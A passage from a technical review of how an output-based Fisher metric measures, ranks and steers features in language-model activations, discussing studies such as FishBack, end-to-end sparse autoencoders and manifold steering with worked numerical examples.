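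The Euclidean length of an activation can also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) swapped either the direction or the length of activations between random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B, using 500 pairs at each of three layers. Swapping the direction caused 87 to 2,560 times as much KL divergence as swapping the length. The ratio grew with depth, which fits the earlier point that the final normalisation discards length, while earlier layers can still turn a change of length into a change of direction. However, part of the ratio may reflect a larger change to the activation, because the swaps were not matched in size and activations of unrelated tokens probably differ much more in direction than in length.

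### Ranking features by removing them

Picozzi tested whether G can rank features by their effect on the output. He used a sparse autoencoder that describes each layer 12 activation of Pythia-410M with 32 active features. In each of 303 tests, he set one active feature to zero, which changed the activation by Δh, and measured the exact KL divergence. The estimate ½ΔhᵀGΔh had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact values. Ranking the features by activation strength gave a correlation of 0.896.

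Both the estimate and the exact KL divergence measure output change, so their agreement tests the quadratic approximation. It does not show that the features are meaningful, because the two could also agree when a random direction is removed. Picozzi writes that the metric does not by itself explain what a feature represents. Activation strength was already a good guide to the output change here, and the tests covered only 57 features from one autoencoder at one layer.

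A rank correlation also does not show whether the estimates are the right size. In the three-token example, suppose a feature contributes 5 to the logit of "yes" and the other two logits are zero, so "yes" has a probability of 98.7%. Removing the feature makes all three tokens equally likely. The exact KL divergence is 1.02 nats, but the formula gives 0.16, because H is small when the model is nearly certain. A feature can therefore look unimportant under G because it has made the model confident.

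The formula also gives the same value for removing a feature as for doubling it, because −Δh and Δh have equal lengths. Lee and Heimersheim cite an observation by Jack Lindsey that removing features changes the output much more than doubling them. They suggest this is related to their own finding that steps that subtract the original activation have unusually large effects. A ranking of features that works for removal may therefore fail for amplification, which needs a separate test.

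Picozzi also tried to predict how selective a removal is, or what fraction of the total change in probability falls on one chosen token. He used the gradient to estimate the removal's effect on an objective, squared that estimate and divided it by the Fisher cost. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the measured fraction, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching, a common method that multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation. The comparison is somewhat uneven because attribution patching estimates the size of an effect rather than its share of the total, and it remained the better predictor of size.

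If only 32 features are active at a token, 32 forward passes are enough to measure every removal exactly, so the approximation saves little. It is more useful for combinations of features. Once a researcher has multiplied each of the 32 steps by J, the matrix H gives the interaction between every pair, whereas measuring all 496 pairs directly would take 496 more passes.

### One feature, different effects

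An autoencoder gives each feature one fixed direction, but the effect of that direction on the output can vary from input to input. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and examined the resulting logit changes. They used three kinds of autoencoder on the 12th layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Their baseline was the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the measured changes came only from removing the feature, not from reconstruction errors.

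They compared features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, with features tied to operations on the prompt, such as copying. In the copying example, the prompt contained a sequence of random words followed by "enlarged" and later repeated the sequence, so the model had to produce "enlarged" again. A feature that helps with copying should raise the logit of whichever word the prompt calls for, so its effect on the logits has no fixed direction.

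Very few features had the same effect everywhere. The effects of factual features often lay in a few dimensions, though usually more than one, while the effects of features for copying and similar operations were mostly scattered. Some of this scatter follows from the design, because the right answer changed from prompt to prompt. Some may also involve tokens that hardly matter to the prediction, because the researchers measured effects on logits, which gives likely and unlikely tokens equal weight. The groups also differed greatly in size, since the copying task yielded only four or five features per autoencoder and the factual task left more than a thousand for analysis.

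These results limit what an averaged metric can show about a feature. A copying feature may have a large length under Ḡ because it matters in many contexts, but that length does not indicate which word the feature will promote. Two features with a cosine near 1 in one context may also have quite different effects in another, so merging them on the basis of one prompt would be a mistake.

### The Local Interaction Basis

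Output effects can also be used to choose features, rather than to measure existing ones. Apollo Research tried this in 2024 in *The Local Interaction Basis*. The method first transforms the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then computes the Jacobian to the next layer on every data point and stacks these Jacobians into one tall matrix. The right singular vectors of this matrix become the new axes, and the singular values set their scale.

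The construction starts at the last layer and works backwards, so the scaling at each layer reflects which directions affect the later layers. At the last layer, it uses only the directions of greatest variance. It doesn't use the output Fisher matrix, so a direction that changes the last layer without affecting the prediction would still count as important. The researchers got similar results when they measured each layer's effect on the final layer directly.

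They compared the new axes with those of principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance alone. One test used small transformers trained to add numbers and return the remainder after division by 113. Across five training runs, PCA's axes in the middle layer included about 14 that seemed irrelevant to the computation, while the new method's axes included three.

Another test used small networks that sort images into ten classes of animals and vehicles. At each layer, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932 as a classifier of animals and vehicles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the whole network scored 0.946. When the researchers set the value along this direction to the average for the image's true category, animal or vehicle, accuracy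 rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the correction gave the network part of the answer, but the increase shows that the network uses the direction.

The method helped much less with language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four axes tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others the researchers inspected had no clear meaning. PCA gave similar axes. With either method, they could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions between features before the model's loss rose by 0.1, and the new method's advantage was small and noisy. The advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model for which they could use more data.

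One possible reason is that the method cannot find more features than the activation has dimensions. If a language model uses more features than that, no set of axes can separate them all. Sparse autoencoders do not have this limit, and the researchers found the autoencoders' features easier to interpret.

### Training sparse autoencoders on the output

A standard sparse autoencoder minimises the squared Euclidean length of its reconstruction error e, but the error's effect on the prediction is about ½eᵀGe. The loss therefore counts a small error along a null direction in full, even though that error barely changes the prediction. Training on KL divergence accounts for this without computing G, by running the rest of the model on the reconstruction and comparing the resulting prediction with the original one.

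*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) introduced this kind of training. It compared autoencoders that raised the model's loss by similar amounts. Those trained on the output used significantly fewer active features per token than those trained to reconstruct the activations, but they reproduced the direction of the original activations much less accurately.

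The poor reconstruction may mean that the output-trained autoencoder dropped parts of the activation that do not matter. It may also mean that the autoencoder found a different activation that leads to the same prediction by another route, in which case its features would misrepresent how the model works. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, points to this second possibility to explain why training on KL alone degrades reconstruction.

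He therefore combined KL with the squared error. For small errors, the combined loss is

‖e‖² + α · KL ≈ eᵀ(I + (α/2)G)e

This is a damped metric like the one used earlier to invert G. The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original in null directions but also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, as identity damping does. Karvonen resets α for every batch so that the two terms have equal size.

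Training this way throughout takes several times as much computation as the standard method. Karvonen instead trained on the squared error and switched to the combined loss for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical run. Replacing activations with reconstructions raises the model's loss, and the late switch cut this increase by 20% to 50% in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In most settings, switching late worked as well as using the combined loss throughout, but it did worse when the autoencoder could use only 20 features per token.

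Much of the error seems to have had a simple structure. A rank-2 correction, which can adjust the autoencoder's output in only two directions, gave more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. This fits the evidence that the network's output is sensitive to few directions, although Karvonen did not compare the correction with the eigenvectors of G.

Lower output error did not reliably give better features. On SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders, fine-tuning improved some scores for one type of autoencoder, including how well single features matched known concepts. It lowered others, such as how well deleting features removed a misleading correlation from a classifier.

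*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) aims to preserve the predictions of linear probes rather than the model's output. Its training loss penalises differences between the predictions of a probe fitted to the reconstructions and those of one fitted to the original activations, averaged over many random targets. This protects information that a probe could recover, whether or not the model uses it. Deshpande explicitly avoids calling the result a Fisher metric, and it contains neither J nor H.

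The difference matters because a probe can be trained on the reconstructions, while the model's later layers stay fixed. If every activation were rotated in the same way, new probes would work as well as before, but the later layers could not use the rotated activations. Deshpande therefore keeps the squared error in the loss so that the reconstructions stay close to the original activations.

In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2 Small, his method reduced the differences between probes by 10.6% to 11.4% with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. On ordinary text, the KL divergence caused by the reconstruction was also 1% to 3% lower than with standard training. But accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a test of whether the model can identify which of two people a sentence refers to. In a test on Pythia-160M, concepts were no easier to read from a few features, and the score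 was slightly lower. Preserving information for probes, preserving the model's behaviour and finding clean concepts are evidently separate goals.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) criticise standard autoencoders for minimising Euclidean error when the model's predictions define a different geometry. They analyse 844 autoencoders from Gemma 2 models and relate reconstruction error to the dimension and curvature of the set of activations at each layer. However, they measure both in Euclidean terms and state that they did not compute the pulled-back metric, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

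### Comparing human concepts with model features

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use a Fisher metric to look for concepts missing from a human description of a task. They give the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. Going underground shortens both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth. They call a hidden concept like this "frustrating".

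To detect one, they compare two known concepts with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. If both concepts are similar to the feature, or both are opposed to it, we would expect them to be similar to each other. If one is similar to the feature and the other is opposed, we would expect them to be opposed to each other. The three are frustrated when the similarity between the concepts has the opposite sign from the one expected.

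One method is to train a small classifier on the activations for a yes-or-no task. If the classifier gives "yes" a probability p, and the gradient of its logit is g, the Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)ggᵀ. This matrix is nearly zero when the classifier is certain, so the method averages it over inputs near the border between "yes" and "no". The average measures sensitivity for that task and that classifier, not how the original model uses its activations.

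The average also has to include different gradients. If g were the same on every input, all cosines would be 1 or −1 and the signs for any three directions would always be consistent, so no frustration could appear. A linear classifier has a constant gradient, so the method works only with a nonlinear one.

In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, the Fisher-based score was higher for the round one (p = 0.0054), while the Euclidean version did not distinguish them (p = 0.118). The method was also tested on two real tasks, detecting sarcastic headlines and telling gulls from terns. For headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two (p = 0.0488), while the Euclidean score did not change. The evidence from these tasks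 is weak because each test compared only ten pairs of models, and these came from tenfold cross-validation, so their training sets overlapped heavily and the comparisons were not independent.

The score also depends incorrectly on the choice of coordinates. It represents each human concept by a covector q, the weights that read the concept from an activation, and each autoencoder feature by a displacement d. It then computes qᵀFd, where F is the averaged Fisher matrix, as if q were also a displacement. The product q · d needs no metric, because it already gives the amount by which adding the feature raises the concept's reading. Using a damped metric M to convert q into the displacement M⁻¹q before comparing it with d would give (M⁻¹q)ᵀMd, which is again q · d. The metric would then affect only the lengths used to normalize the cosine.

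### Agreement between models

Picozzi used output distances to compare ten models, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and included transformers and other architectures. He gave each model the same 200 sentence openings and computed the Fisher–Rao distance between its predictions for every pair of openings. He then ranked the pairs by distance for each model and compared the rankings. The mean rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 when he used cosine distances between activations halfway through the models.

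These output distances use no hidden activations or Jacobian, so the 0.88 shows that the models' predictions are related in similar ways, not that the models have the same features. Changing a network's internal coordinates as in the first section, or replacing the network with a lookup table that gave the same predictions, would not change its score. We should also expect some agreement between models that predict the same language well, and Picozzi proves that low prediction error forces the distances to converge.

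The choice of distance explains much of the gap. Cosine distances between last-layer activations gave a correlation of only 0.61, although these activations determine the predictions almost directly. At that layer, nearly all of the rise to 0.88 must come from measuring distance through the unembedding and softmax. The result therefore supports using the output metric to compare contexts, but it does not show that the middle layers of different models are more alike than their cosine distances suggest.

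The models split text into tokens differently, which could have distorted the comparison. To check, Picozzi converted each prediction into probabilities for the first byte of the following text, so that all models had the same set of outcomes. Agreement between models with different tokens was then 0.91.

He also looked for directions shared between models by comparing the probability changes that the leading eigenvectors of H produce in each one. Most of the overlap arose because models from different families give the same words similar probabilities. About 9% of the overlap remained after he accounted for this.

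### Features that the model does not use on a given input

The main objection to judging features by their output effect is that a model may compute a feature without using it on the current input. G then gives the feature a length of zero, as if it did not exist. In the three-token example, G would be the same whether the third number of h recorded the speaker's mood, the language of the text or anything else.

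*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes between how a feature reads from the activation and how it writes to it. The weights that detect a feature may have a clear meaning even when the direction it writes does not, or vice versa. G measures only the effect of what a feature writes, not what made the feature active.

A researcher can average G over more varied inputs, since a feature that doesn't affect the output in one context may affect it in another. How well this works depends on how often the model uses the feature. If the model uses it on one input in a thousand, a random sample needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The researcher could find one sooner by choosing inputs to activate the feature, but that requires some idea of what the feature is for.

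The sequence metric G_seq, like the Jacobian lens, also detects features that the model prepares for later tokens, such as an athlete's sport. But G_seq may not detect this feature if the continuation never mentions the sport.

Redundancy is harder to handle, because a feature the model is using can show no effect on the output. Suppose two features with values a and b raise the logit of "yes" by a + b, up to a maximum of 1, and both values are 1. Changing either feature slightly, or removing it entirely, has no effect. Removing both lowers the logit by 1, which changes the output by 0.120 nats if "yes" started at 50%. Detecting this requires changing the features together or using an input on which only one of them is active.

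Another reply is to measure the effect somewhere other than the output. The same feature can have zero length under one metric and a large length under another, because the two metrics measure effects in different places.

| Question about a feature | Where to measure |
|---|---|
| Does it change the next word? | Next-token probabilities |
| Does it change the text that follows? | Probabilities at all later positions |
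| Does the next layer respond to it? | Activations of the next layer |
| Does it change where the model attends? | Attention weights in later layers |
| Could someone read it from the activation? | Predictions of a newly fitted probe |

If researchers measure effects at enough places in a network, almost any feature will matter somewhere, so they should choose the metric before looking at the results. The Local Interaction Basis measures effects at the next layer, which detects features that don't affect the prediction but also counts activity that later layers may cancel out.

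Some information in a model's activations may never affect its output. For example, a probe might recover the typeface of a scanned document from a model that never uses it. The output metric would give this information a length of zero. That would be correct for predicting or changing the model's behaviour, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the model has encoded, for instance to check whether its activations reveal private information. That researcher would need a probe instead.

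## Testing the metric by intervening on activations

If G measures how much a step changes the prediction, researchers should be able to use it to steer a model with fewer side effects. Two preprints from 2026 report that this works. A third, from May 2026, instead proposes steering so that activations stay in the regions where they naturally lie.

### The least-disturbance step

Suppose a researcher wants to raise a score by ρ, and the score's gradient at the current activation is q. To first order, a step δ raises the score by qᵀδ, so any step with qᵀδ = ρ gives the desired increase. Wang and colleagues choose the one with the smallest estimated KL divergence, ½δᵀGδ.

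The gradient of this cost with respect to δ is Gδ. At the minimum it must be a multiple of q, for the same reason as in dual steering. So Gδ = νq for some number ν, which gives δ = νG⁺q. Here G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero. Choosing ν so that qᵀδ = ρ gives

δ = ρG⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

at a cost of ρ²/(2qᵀG⁺q). The formula requires q to have no component along a null direction. If it had one, stepping along that direction would change the score without changing the prediction, and the minimum cost would be zero. Damping G removes this requirement.

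In the three-token example, the upper-left block of G has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75), and its inverse has rows (6, 2) and (2, 2). To raise the logit of "yes" by 0.1, we use q = (1, 0, 0) and ρ = 0.1. Then G⁺q is (6, 2, 0) and qᵀG⁺q is 6, so the step is (0.1, 0.033, 0), whereas Euclidean steering moves along q.

| | Start | Euclidean step (0.1, 0, 0) | Least-disturbance step (0.1, 0.033, 0) |
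|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 50% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Probability of "no" | 25% | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| Probability of "maybe" | 25% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| Estimated KL (nats) | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.00083 |

Both steps raise the logit of "yes" by 0.1, but the least-disturbance step raises its probability by less, which is partly why it disturbs the output less. A researcher who cares about the probability should use the gradient of the probability, which is (0.25, −0.25, 0). For a rise of 2.5 percentage points, the least-disturbance step is then (0.1, 0, 0), which disturbs the output by 0.00125 nats. The Euclidean step is (0.05, −0.05, 0), which disturbs it by about 0.0019 nats. The reduction is again a third, but the best direction has changed, so any comparison of steering methods depends on which change the methods must all produce.

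Any other step that achieves the same change disturbs the output more, by exactly ½eᵀGe, where e is its difference from the least-disturbance step. In the table, e is 0.033 along the second axis, which accounts for the gap of 0.00042 nats. If e lies along directions that barely affect the output, the extra disturbance is close to zero, however long e is. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the cosine between a steering vector and the best direction a poor guide to the vector's quality. A vector found by a crude method can be at a large Euclidean angle from the best direction and still disturb the output little more than necessary.

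### Steering verb forms

Wang and colleagues tested their method, FishBack, on changing verbs from the base form ("run") to three other forms ("runs", "running" and "ran"). They measured success by the concept probability, the new form's share of the total probability on the listed verbs. Each method had to bring this share to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in sentences from web text. They then compared the methods at exactly equal shares.

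They measured side effects by removing the listed verbs, rescaling the other tokens' probabilities to sum to one, and computing the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering. They used 50 contexts per verb form and layer in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and 100 in Qwen3-8B.

The experiments used five existing methods as baselines. CAA adds the average difference between the activations of contrasting examples, and ActAdd uses the difference for a single pair of prompts. ITI takes its directions from probes on attention heads, ReFT trains a small edit to the activation, and Representation Surgery fits an affine map. The experiments also included a Euclidean version of FishBack, which still recomputes the gradient at every step but replaces G with the identity matrix. The last row of the table compares FishBack with the best baseline in each case.

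The table gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's and, in brackets, the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower. It covers all four tested layers of GPT-2 Small but only the early and middle layers of the larger models.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
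| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Euclidean version | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The Euclidean row is the most informative about the metric, because the baselines also find their direction differently from FishBack and keep it fixed along the way. On Qwen3-8B, plain gradient steering did worse relative to FishBack than CAA did. This fits the earlier point that a difference between activations, such as CAA's vector, is already a displacement.

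Each ratio is calculated only from cases where both methods reached all four targets. ActAdd reached 13% of its targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its ratio covers only the minority of cases where it worked. On Qwen3-8B, the Euclidean version reached 23% to 36% of its targets, depending on the layer, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack. The ratio of 2.45 therefore comes from 165 cases, compared with 399 for the best baseline.

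FishBack also modifies the step given by the formula. Wang and colleagues found that the damped direction sometimes had such a small component along the gradient q that reaching the target took impractically long steps. They therefore fixed the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models, and used G only to choose the part of the step perpendicular to q. In the larger models, the median cosine between the damped direction and q was between 0.68 and 0.87, so this rule usually turned the step further from q than the formula would have.

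Such a step can disturb the output more than the Euclidean step does. In the three-token example, the formula's direction has a cosine of 0.95 with q. Lowering the cosine to 0.5 gives the step (0.1, 0.173, 0), which disturbs the output by about 0.0082 nats, more than six times as much as the Euclidean step. The results therefore show that G usefully corrected the gradient, but they do not directly test the least-disturbance formula.

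Wang and colleagues also tested whether the Jacobian J is necessary. At the final activation, J is the identity and the formula reduces to a small step of the dual steering described earlier. At earlier layers, they used the output matrix H without carrying it back through J. When both versions reached all four targets, using H alone caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target KL as G in GPT-2 Small, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The Llama-3-8B results were inconclusive. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, the direction from H had a median cosine of about 0.95 with the gradient, so H barely corrected the gradient.

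### When the metric helps

The advantage nearly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Comparing the metric with six other methods on three verb forms gives 18 comparisons at each layer. Only one was statistically significant at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, and only two were at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, all 18 were significant at layer 11, the deepest layer tested.

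For small steps, theory gives the advantage in any single case. The cost of the Euclidean step divided by the cost of the least-disturbance step is

(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀq)²

when G has an inverse. In the first two dimensions of the three-token example, this is 0.25 · 6 = 1.5. The ratio is 1 when q is an eigenvector of G, since both methods then choose the same direction. It can never exceed (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the condition number of G, and this limit is 2 in the example.

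Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results in late layers to a lower condition number, which lowers the limit. Their measurements only partly support this. In Llama-3-8B, the condition number is about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, but 10 of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16 and only one at layer 24. A condition number of 3,900 still allows a ratio of almost 1,000. In GPT-2 Small, the limit is above ten million, but the median advantage over Euclidean steering was 1.30. The limit is evidently too loose to explain these results, and the position of q relative to the eigenvectors must matter much more.

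They also tested two simple measures of that position. At the deepest layers of the larger models, these measures had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.62 with the advantage in individual cases. The correlations were near zero at the earliest layers, and one was −0.41 at layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, which they do not explain.

Picozzi had more success because he computed the ratio itself, adjusted for damping. For a direction u, he divided uᵀGu by (qᵀu)² to get the output change per unit of squared change in the score. He then divided the gradient's value by the damped direction's value. In the three-token example, a heavy damping of 0.25 changes the direction from (1, 0.33, 0) to (1, 0.25, 0) and lowers the predicted advantage from 1.5 to about 1.45.

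He computed this prediction before each intervention, then adjusted the size of both steps until they produced the same change in the score, and compared the KL divergences they caused. The test covered 11 models from six families, three steering objectives, three depths, 12 contexts per objective and three intervention sizes. Of 3,564 planned measurements, 3,515 were usable. The median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967, with a 95% interval from 0.957 to 0.975. On logarithmic scales, the slope of measured against predicted advantage was 0.982, so the prediction held for large advantages as well as small ones. As the interventions grew, the prediction began to overestimate the advantage.

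A researcher could use the prediction to decide whether the metric is worth computing accurately. If a rough estimate of the ratio is 1.1, ordinary gradient steering will do almost as well as steering corrected with the metric, but not if the estimate is 20.

To test larger changes, Picozzi took short steps and recomputed both directions after each one, until the score had changed by 0.05 to 0.4 nats. The test covered 216 prompts and 16 models. The sum of the steps' KL divergences was 11 to 127 times smaller along the Fisher path than along the Euclidean path. These ratios are not a comparison of the final predictions, because the sum depends on how many steps the path is divided into. A change with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats in one step adds up to only about 0.001 nats when made in ten equal steps.

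He also compared single edits that made GPT-2 prefer a new answer to a factual question. Both edits shifted the log-odds by 5, but across 30 facts the Euclidean edit changed the other tokens' distribution about 10.6 times as much as the Fisher edit, measured by KL. The advantages he found are much larger than the 1.3 to 2.5 that Wang and colleagues found against their Euclidean version. The studies differ in tasks, damping and the size of the changes, and only Wang and colleagues fixed the cosine with the gradient, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

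### What a low off-target KL leaves out

Part of this success was guaranteed, because the method minimises an estimate of KL divergence, which is also what the tests measure. It must therefore outperform the alternatives wherever the estimate is accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theory already settles whether the correction reduces the KL divergence caused by small steps. Their experiments add evidence that the advantage holds for larger steps and under the approximations needed for 8B models.

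Wang and colleagues' score also differs from the minimised quantity, and the difference hides some side effects. The score ignores every change among the listed verbs, and the concept probability pools all of them, so steering that turned "run" into "walks" instead of "runs" would count as a complete success with no disturbance. This matters because they selected contexts in which verb forms held at least 70% of the probability. They justify the score by stating that the concept tokens hold only a small share, which contradicts that selection rule. Reporting the KL within the verb list, after accounting for the intended change of form, would reveal these side effects.

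Ratios also don't show the size of the disturbance. Falls from 0.002 to 0.001 nats and from 2 to 1 nats both give a ratio of 2, but only the second would be obvious to someone reading the output.

A more serious concern is that a next-token metric can favor steps with side effects it does not measure. As in the earlier example about France, G can assign a small length to a direction that changes a later answer, and the least-disturbance formula may then use that direction heavily. The Euclidean metric doesn't favor that direction. Picozzi partly addressed this by measuring whole continuations in his test of reusable steps, but those continuations were fixed text, not text the model generated. Low KL at each position of a fixed text doesn't establish that text written under steering would be fluent, or that a later answer would stay correct.

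The tasks are also narrow, since a verb's form is visible in a single token, while honesty or a willingness to refuse usually shows only over several sentences. Picozzi did test agreement with the user, truthfulness and writing style in two small chat models, with 12 prompts per comparison. At equal average change in the objective, off-target KL was 8 to 74 times lower for reducing agreement with the user, and 4 to 550 times lower for style. These wide ranges and the small number of prompts make it hard to predict the result in a new case. Both papers are preprints, so replications by other groups would be valuable.

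### Following the natural activations

A different explanation for the side effects of steering is that a straight step can move an activation to a place where the model's activations don't normally lie. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, while a path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

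In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer, reduced these averages to 64 dimensions with PCA, and fitted a smooth curve through them.

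They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each question, they kept the probability of every possible answer and put the remaining probability into a single class called "other". They averaged these distributions by answer and took square roots, so that distances matched the Hellinger distance.

They then checked whether pairs of points that were far apart on the activation curve were also far apart on the output curve. Activation distance correlated more strongly with output distance when measured along the curve than in a straight line. In the case of ages, straight-line distance was a particularly poor guide to output distance.

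The researchers tested steering by moving activations between pairs of answers in 50 steps, either along the curve or a straight line, and averaging the predictions over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed through the answers in order. Along the straight line, it often jumped between distant answers, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. They scored each path by its "output energy", which adds up how far its predictions were from the output curve, so lower values mean more natural predictions.

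| Task | Distance correlation, along curve / straight line | Output energy, along curve / straight line | R² with activation curve, output-optimised path / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

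The last column reports the reverse experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. They started the search from a straight line. The resulting paths bent only partly towards the activation curve, and least for ages. An R² of 1 would mean that a path lay exactly on the activation curve in the directions they compared.

The energy comparison has the same weakness as the tests of G, because the score rewards closeness to a curve fitted to the same task. It also favours the curved path because the straight path replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages, while the curved path changed only the 64 fitted dimensions and left the rest of the prompt's activation intact. Some of the straight path's unnatural predictions may come from this loss of context. A straight path confined to the same 64 dimensions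 would show how much the curvature contributes.

Experiments with other shapes gave similar results. When the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt, moving activations along a fitted surface changed one grid coordinate and left the other almost fixed. In a small video model of a car in a valley, the correlation between activation and output distances was 0.99 along the activation curve and 0.06 along a straight line. However, Wurgaft and colleagues defined that model's output probabilities by the distances from its activation to points on the curve, which ensured close agreement. The decoded images are better evidence, because the car moved smoothly when the activation followed the curve and became blurred when it followed the straight line.

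### Two geometries that can disagree

Wurgaft and colleagues express each approach as a metric. Their density metric multiplies the identity matrix by a number that is small where natural activations are common and large where they are rare. Their pullback metric uses the Jacobian to convert distances between natural outputs into distances between activations. They conclude that the two metrics give approximately the same paths.

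Unlike G, the density metric treats all directions at a point equally, so the shortest small step that produces a given change in the score is along the gradient, as in Euclidean steering. The density metric can improve a route over a longer distance, but it cannot provide the local correction that gave steering with G its advantage in the experiments.

The two approaches can also produce different routes. Suppose the model is certain of "Monday" and the researcher wants "Thursday". The shortest route in Fisher–Rao distance moves probability directly from one to the other and has length π. Passing through near-certainty of "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" takes three such moves, with a total length of 3π. The direct jump is therefore shorter under a metric that counts only output change, but Wurgaft and colleagues call it "teleportation" and treat it as a fault. Their output-optimised paths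 avoided it because the optimisation required the outputs to follow the natural curve from the start.

The better route depends on the purpose. The intermediate points do not matter if the researcher wants to replace one answer completely. If the researcher wants to raise a person's estimated age slightly, a path through neighbouring ages is clearly better than a mixture of 30 and 80. Many other changes, such as replacing one city with another, have no natural order to follow.

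The search for output-optimised paths also had little freedom to leave the natural region. It could change only 32 dimensions, which Wurgaft and colleagues had chosen because natural activations vary along them. For weekdays, the output has eight classes and therefore seven free probabilities, so at any point at least 25 of the 32 directions are null, and the output does not determine how the path moves along them. The R² comparison also does not measure drift outside the few directions in which the activation curve extends.

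For months, letters and ages, they added a penalty that kept the activation's length close to its natural value, to discourage a "high-norm shortcut". The need for this penalty suggests that unnatural activations can produce natural-looking answers. The experiments therefore show that the two geometries can agree within a restricted space, but leave open whether output-optimised paths would stay near natural activations in all 4,096 dimensions.

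The tests also merge all tokens except the answer tokens into "other", which hides any change among them, and they cover only the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues list longer outputs and more abstract concepts, such as refusal, as future work. Fitting the curves for letters and ages required knowing the order of the answers in advance, and nobody knows what the corresponding order would be for refusal.

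### An experiment to separate the two views

The most useful test would compare steps on which the two views disagree. At a middle layer, a researcher could construct two sets of steps with equally low predicted output change under the metric for the whole sequence and full vocabulary. One set would end where natural activations are common and the other where they are rare. All the steps would need the same Euclidean length, and it would have to be large because the sequence metric already predicts how short steps affect later text.

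After each step, the model would write a continuation and answer a follow-up question. In the weekday task, after answering "Thursday", the model could be asked which day comes next. If fluency and later answers got worse only in the second set, then whether an activation lies in the natural region would provide information that the output metric doesn't capture. If both sets did equally well, leaving the natural region would be harmless as long as the predicted output change stayed low.

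A complementary test would compare pairs of steps that end in equally common regions of activation space but differ in predicted output change. If the step with the lower prediction caused less disturbance, the metric would provide information that the density of activations does not.

The same experiment could include a method that uses both kinds of information. The damped formula minimises ½δᵀ(G + αR)δ, and choosing R as the inverse covariance of natural activations penalises steps more along directions in which those activations vary little. The covariance captures only the overall spread of the activations, so if they lie on a circle, the method would not detect that the centre is empty. Comparing this method with the fitted curve would show whether such detail affects the text the model then writes.
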